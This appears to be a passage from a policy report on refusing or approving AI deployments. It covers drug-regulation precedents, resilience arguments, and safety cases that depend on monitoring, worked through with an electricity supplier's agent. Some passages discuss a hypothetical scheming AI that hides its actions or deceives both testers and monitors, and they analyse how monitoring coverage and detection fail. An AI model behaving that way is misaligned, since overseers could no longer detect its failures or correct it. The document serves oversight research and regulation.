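Something like this seems to have happened to American drug makers after 1962. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon tracked who introduced new drugs and weighted each drug by its first three years of sales.

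| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of innovation from the four most innovative firms | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Share of innovation from the four largest firms | 24% | 25% | 49% |

The four largest firms' share of all drug sales stayed at about a quarter throughout, so they had not simply grown. Stricter regulation is a plausible cause because it raised the cost and risk of developing a drug. But the table cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of other changes in the 1960s, and the largest firms pulled ahead only in the last period.

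Buyers pay more when fewer companies compete. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that a generic drug sells for 6 percent less than the original when one company makes it, and 48 percent less when two do. If a monitoring rule left only one supplier of some AI service, the resulting price increase could cost customers far more than the monitoring.

A regulator can reduce this effect. It could exempt small companies, as Anthropic's framework does, but a small company can build a dangerous system. The conditional version of the principle is a better test because it is based on possible harm, and it would not affect most start-ups. Small developers could also share a monitoring service or rely on the company that hosts their model. Some costs also grow with use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for its monitored models, which suggests that at least part of the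 cost would be lower for a smaller firm.

The drug industry also moved some of its activity abroad. Grabowski and Vernon counted drugs discovered by American laboratories that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, only 6 of 57 reached Britain before the United States. In 1972–74, 18 of 28 did, and 12 of those 18 were still not available to Americans. Before 1966, large American firms did virtually all their first tests on people at home, but in 1974 they did about half of them abroad.

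American drug firms kept most of their research at home. In 1974 they spent 15 percent of their research budgets abroad, though that share had doubled within a few years. They still wanted to sell in the United States, and the FDA was reluctant to accept foreign trials. A rule that applies to everything sold in a country gives developers little reason to leave, since they must meet it wherever they are based. But a developer can escape rules on research and internal use by moving its laboratory. American drug law had a similar flaw. It forbade firms to export drugs the FDA had not approved, which encouraged them to build factories overseas.

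AI developers may find it easier to move than drug makers did. They can serve customers from data centres in another country, and published weights can be copied across borders for free. But chips, electricity and specialist staff are hard to relocate quickly. A country that refused deployments too readily might lose some developers and would then have less influence over how they worked, which is a reason to refuse only when the danger is serious.

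### Resilience instead of refusal

Kapoor and colleagues published their essay in November 2026 to launch STABL, a research organisation. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what the systems can do. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, and call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They think slowing a technology can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake obstructs progress. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on changing what systems can do and how developers release them, and argued that society must also adapt.

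Kapoor and Narayanan make the case against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on harms that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Refusing a deployment because it cannot be supervised always means acting on undemonstrated harm. It also restricts people who are not responsible when the feared harm is misuse by customers, but not when the fear is that the system itself might fail. It bypasses ordinary lawmaking if no legislature has approved the rule.

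They also argue that restricting dangerous AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best. To make restrictions last, a government would have to keep extending them to more models and more research. They see a more encouraging precedent in software security, where programs that search for flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and defenders turned them into standard tools. For AI, they recommend paying people to report flaws in more kinds of software, helping schools and hospitals test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

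A defender of refusal can accept nearly all of this. The chokepoint argument concerns abilities that spread from one model to another. It is a strong argument against banning open weights, but a much weaker one against refusing a particular deployment. If a regulator keeps the unmonitored dosing program out of waterworks, it doesn't matter that anyone can download a similar program, because the waterworks are not running it.

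Resilience also depends on supervision. A town's reserve of clean water protects it only if somebody notices that the main supply is contaminated. If a system hides its failures, nobody knows to use the backup, so an authority may have to require monitoring before investment in recovery does much good.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended, that governments have done little to build resilience, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* (3 December 2026) that operators of critical American infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard it. Refusing the most dangerous unsupervisable uses would give defenders time to strengthen their defences. A government might also treat the refusals as a substitute for building resilience, though this would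 be harder if each refusal had an expiry date.

Better defences would also change which refusals make sense. If backup systems halved the loss in the example from 1,000 to 500, the break-even probability for an unsupervised release would double to 0.02. At p = 0.005, supervised and unsupervised releases would both be worth 7.5, so the authority would no longer have a reason to insist on supervision.

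## Unsupervisability within a safety case

A regulator rarely knows how likely a system is to cause a disaster, so it has to judge the developer's argument that the risk is low enough. A safety case sets out that argument in a form that outsiders can check. If nobody can supervise the system, whether its safety case holds depends on how much of the argument relies on supervision.

### How a safety case is built

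*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this lift will not fall". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as a test in which the cable held ten times the weight of a full lift. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why the result of one test is relevant to years of daily use. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

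Engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. If the tested cable was new and the installed one has begun to rust, the test no longer supports the claim. The engineers can replace the cable, test a rusty one, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Under Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, they continue until no credible doubt could change the conclusion.

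Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Regulators set a goal and left the operator to show how it would meet that goal, instead of prescribing a design. Car makers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted the method. Britain's Ministry of Defence expects a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment, so a system that is safe in one setting needs a new argument for another.

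The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. AISI's researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's commitment to an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI is still working towards safety cases, which it describes as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

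Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two types of safety case. A developer can argue that its system cannot do serious harm, or it can admit that the system can and argue that safeguards keep the risk low. A lack of supervision affects these two arguments very differently.

### An agent that cannot do serious harm

Suppose an electricity supplier wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions online. The agent reads each question and picks one of 300 replies the supplier has approved. To protect customers' privacy, the supplier keeps no record of the conversations, so nobody would notice if the agent started picking badly.

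| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent will not cause death or serious injury (top claim) | The three claims below |
| It cannot change an account or cut off anyone's power | Engineers inspected its permissions and found no connection to those systems |
| It can send only approved replies | Separate software blocks all other text, and did so in every test |
| No approved reply could seriously harm anyone, even in answer to the wrong question | Two safety engineers read all 300 |

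The argument is that the agent can harm customers only through what it does or what it tells them, and that the supplier has made both safe. An engineer finds a defeater. One of the agent's replies states that most power cuts end within an hour, so a customer whose ventilator is running on battery might wait instead of calling for help. The supplier rewrites the reply.

This argument does not depend on monitoring, so the lack of monitoring does not weaken it. A strict authority would still have to refuse the agent.

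It is harder to argue that a model isn't clever enough to do harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. The company's tests suggested that the model fell short.

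*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) looks for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires concealment. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show how a scheming AI would behave, but they do show that access to an important system can be enough to cause severe harm. The electricity supplier's argument is stronger because it concerns what the agent can reach, which engineers can inspect.

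### An agent that needs monitoring

The supplier now wants the agent to handle house moves, which means letting it order the remote disconnection of empty homes. If it picks the wrong home, it could cut off power to someone who depends on a ventilator. The supplier can no longer argue that the agent is incapable of serious harm, so it instead argues that monitoring keeps the risk acceptable.

Each order waits an hour before the power goes off. During that hour, an automated monitor checks the order against the home's recent electricity use and a list of customers who have medical equipment. It sends suspicious orders to staff, who can cancel them. The agent will place 100,000 orders a year. The supplier's staff now disconnect about 20 homes a year by mistake, which the regulator accepts as the limit.

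| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent will cause no more than 20 wrongful disconnections a year (top claim) | The four claims below |
| About 1 order in 1,000, or 100 a year, will be wrong | A trial in which staff checked every order |
| The monitor will check 98% of wrong orders | System records |
| It will flag 95% of the wrong orders it checks | Tests with planted errors |
| Staff will cancel 95% of the flagged wrong orders in time | Timed exercises |

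Multiplying the last three figures (coverage × detection × remediation) gives 0.88. The supplier would therefore stop about 88 of the 100 wrong orders and let 12 through, which is within the limit. Manheim and Homewood suggest this calculation for organisations with no better way to measure their supervision.

Now suppose a new privacy rule stops the monitor from reading the meter data and the medical list. The monitor can't check any orders, so coverage falls to zero, and so does the whole product. All 100 wrong orders go through, five times the limit, and the top claim is false. The trial of the agent is as sound as before, but it supported only the figure of 100 errors.

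The supplier could try to fix the safety case by making the agent more accurate. It would have to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 order in 5,000 is wrong, which would take about 15,000 test orders without a mistake. Or it could remove the agent's ability to disconnect homes and return to the inability argument.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, built a more detailed case of this type in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. It covers an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold.

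In the safety case, the developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and estimates how high the risk could rise over the next month. It also commits to fixing the problem, or in an extreme case restricting access, within a month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold. If the forecast stays below the threshold for that month, the developer should always be able to act before the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer that stopped testing would not see the risk rising, so it could not promise to respond in time, and the top claim would lose its support. The month is a placeholder, and a real developer would need evidence of how fast it can respond.

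### Documenting the supervision

Manheim and Homewood want developers to record each method of control or oversight in a form with seven fields. The supplier could fill it in like this:

| Field | What it records | The supplier's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight / control | A name or short description of the method | Automated checks on disconnection orders, with staff who can cancel them |
| Time-scope and type | Whether it works before, during or after operation, and what type of control or oversight it is | During operation; automated detection that alerts a person |
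| Purpose / risks mitigated | The risks it addresses, from the organisation's list of risks | Cutting off a home where someone still lives |
| Human involvement | What people do | Two trained staff, on duty day and night, review flagged orders and can cancel them without asking a manager |
| Feasibility conditions | What has to be true for the method to work | Orders wait an hour; meter data are less than a day old; the medical list is complete |
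| Failure modes | How it could fail or leave a risk unaddressed | Too many false alarms; customers missing from the list; an order that bypasses the monitor |
| Review plan | How and when people will review it | Planted errors every week; a full review each quarter and after any change to the agent |

The form is most useful when the entries are specific enough for an inspector to check. The inspector could look for customers missing from the medical list, or visit at three in the morning to see whether two people are on duty. An entry such as "A human reviews suspicious activity" is too vague to check.

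Manheim and Homewood also adapted part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model into a five-level scale:

1. The team hasn't defined its risks, doesn't measure its controls and publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood would treat any controls it does have as "safety-washing".
2. It publicises some safeguards, but they rest on a patchy view of the risks and miss important ones.
3. It correctly and publicly matches supervision methods to risks, but doesn't monitor every important risk.
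4. It combines risk analysis with suitable supervision and publishes both with the model, but covers only some stages of the system's life or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It supervises all the relevant risks it has found, along with those disclosed for similar systems. It publishes its safeguards before even internal use, watches for new uses and risks, and prepares for the risk that remains.

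If the supplier published its form but had no plan for an agent that reveals customers' addresses, it would reach level 3 at best. The scale weights publication heavily, so a company with excellent but secret monitoring would score badly. The scale also sets no minimum for how many failures the supervision must catch, and a regulator needs figures for that.

### What counts as evidence that monitoring works

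Suppose the supplier reports that its monitor catches 95 percent of wrong orders. If the supplier planted 200 wrong orders and the monitor flagged 190, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91 percent. At that rate, about 15 wrongful disconnections a year would get past the monitor, which is still acceptable. If the supplier planted only 20 and the monitor flagged 19, the result would also be 95 percent, but the true rate could be about 75 percent and 30 homes might lose power. The supplier should therefore report the number of tests as well as the percentage.

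The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by making their tests harsh. The testers who try to defeat the safeguards must be more competent on average than the novices the developer worries about, and their requests must represent the ways a novice might use the assistant to do harm. The supplier could likewise plant errors that are harder to spot than the agent's usual ones.

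A monitor that flagged every order would catch every error but be useless. If the supplier's monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of correct orders, it produces about 1,960 false alarms a year and 93 real ones, so one alarm in 22 is real. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent, only one alarm in 106 would be real, and staff who are nearly always right to dismiss an alarm will start dismissing them without looking. If staff cancelled only 70 percent of the flagged errors, 35 wrongful disconnections a year would get through, even though the monitor's detection rate hadn't changed.

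An average response time can hide dangerous delays. Staff might resolve alarms in 12 minutes on average but still take more than an hour for one in 20, perhaps because several arrive together at night. The supplier should report the share of alarms that staff resolve within an hour, including at the worst times of the week.

These figures hold only under the test conditions. The monitor treats low electricity use as a sign that a home is empty. If the supplier takes on a seaside town of holiday flats, where an occupied home may use little power for weeks, the detection rate from the trial will no longer apply. The evidence should include the version of the agent tested, the kinds of homes, and the number of staff and orders.

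### Objections to safety cases

Developers can argue only about dangers they have thought of. Manheim and Homewood think the "unknown unknown" risks of frontier AI challenge the idea that anyone can identify them all in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, whereas aircraft engineers work from a specification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The electricity supplier might never consider that a burglar could use the agent to find out which homes are empty.

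A written case at least lets other people look for what is missing. In their review of the Google DeepMind case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues independently worked out how the model might cause severe harm, then wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case is inadequate. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start earlier. They complain that AI safety cases tend to argue, once a model is finished, that tests found nothing wrong with it. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

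Both methods find more risks, but neither can find them all. Supervision can reveal some of the rest, because someone who watches a system in use may notice a failure that nobody predicted. An inability case doesn't depend on supervision, but if its argument is wrong and the system is unsupervised, nobody will find out until the harm is obvious. Losing this check matters little for an agent that can send only 300 approved replies, but could matter a great deal for a frontier model.

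Reviewers may also lack the expertise or independence to challenge a developer. Six people reviewed the Google DeepMind case, some of whom had never worked on a safety case. They spent about four person-months on a single round of review and had little contact with the company. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Some of the faults they listed were departures from a particular notation, which matter much less than the counterexamples.

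Still, this small team found serious gaps using mostly public documents. They judged that the company's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The result suggests that capable reviewers exist and that limited access is the bigger obstacle. The team recommends that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, so that they don't inherit its assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends appointing challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Neither measure makes reviewers independent if the developer chooses and pays them.

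A well-written case may also persuade people who don't understand it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think the danger is growing because developers are in a hurry and can now have AI write the documents. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement, structured like a small safety case, showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and listing what they don't understand. The supplier's director, for example, might have to predict how many more homes would lose power if the company halved its night staff. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

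The third objection is that a safety case may not provide enough confidence. Suppose the supplier is 95 percent confident in each of the four claims that support its second case. The doubts add up to 20 percent, so its confidence in the top claim should be at least 80 percent. If the claims are independent, it can multiply the four confidence figures instead and get 81 percent. To reach 99.9 percent by adding up the doubts, it would need to be 99.975 percent confident in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both methods to part of a case about cyber misuse, and left open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed when harms could be catastrophic.

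One reply is that a safety case can be useful without numerical probabilities. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case declined to publish probabilities because they thought the inputs were too subjective. Instead, they graded the evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". These grades help a developer find the weakest claim in its case, but a regulator still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

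A better reply is to support the same claim with separate arguments. Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident that its model can't do serious harm, and its monitoring would stop nine tenths of the harm if that turned out to be wrong. The remaining doubt falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. This reduction holds only if the two arguments can't fail for the same reason, as they might if a model could deceive both the testers and the monitor. If the model couldn't be supervised, the developer would lose the monitoring, and the remaining doubt would be ten times as large.

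### When the monitoring degrades

Engineers usually don't need to revise the safety case for a conventional machine until someone changes the design, but an AI system may change without its owner's involvement. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the electricity supplier's agent could make different mistakes from those it made in tests. According to Barrett and colleagues, businesses that use frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own, but developers don't currently supply one.

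Monitoring can also deteriorate while the agent stays the same. The medical list goes out of date, experienced staff leave, or a software change hides some orders from the monitor. This is easy to miss, because a week with no flagged errors could mean that the agent made none or that the monitor missed them. The supplier can tell which by continuing to plant errors and checking whether the monitor catches them.

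The supplier can also work out in advance when its safety case would no longer hold. If coverage and remediation stay the same, detection can fall to about 86 percent before more than 20 wrong orders a year get through. The supplier might therefore suspend disconnections if detection falls below 90 percent, which leaves some margin. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer also has a policy of acting before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

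Real developers have been vaguer about when a safety case needs updating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the company may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and notes that the company could say more about what would make an update necessary. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case found no adequate account of how long it would stay valid. This was a particular weakness because developers try to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks. The reviewers wanted the company to state what behaviour would invalidate the case.

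The supplier shouldn't rely on a manager to notice that the case has lapsed. It could program the system so that no disconnection goes ahead until the monitor has checked it, much as Biogen Idec stops supplying natalizumab for a patient whose checklist is missing. Similarly, under OpenAI's training guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

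After a lapse, the supplier can return to the version that sends approved replies, because that version's safety case never depended on monitoring. The supplier doesn't have to switch the agent off completely, and a lapse doesn't mean the agent has harmed anyone.

### What a separate refusal rule would add

A regulator that refuses every system without an adequate safety case puts the burden of proof on the applicant. It therefore applies the presumptive version of the principle to systems that nobody can supervise. It would approve the supplier's first agent and refuse the second once the monitoring was gone, without needing a special rule about supervision.

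*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a regime might develop. Companies would first submit a structured case that a frontier training run was acceptably safe. Later, each run might need regulators' approval in advance, and it would not go ahead unless they were assured that its risks were low enough. Regulators might eventually authorise deployments as well.

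Most AI products don't need a safety case before they go on sale, and a separate refusal rule would be most useful for these. A regulator could ask who can see a system's failures and who can stop the system, which wouldn't require months of review. The regulator might refuse a few systems that a full safety case would have shown to be safe, so applicants should be able to submit one in response.

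A separate rule requiring working supervision, however persuasive the inability case, could also help where the possible harm is catastrophic. A good inability case for a model that nobody could monitor might leave a regulator 90 percent convinced. That is plenty for an agent that answers questions about electricity bills, but far too little for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and nobody yet knows how to reach the necessary confidence by argument alone.

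OpenAI has suggested something similar for the development of new models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, and wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't yet specified the limit or how a developer would pass the check, so nobody can tell how many models it would stop.
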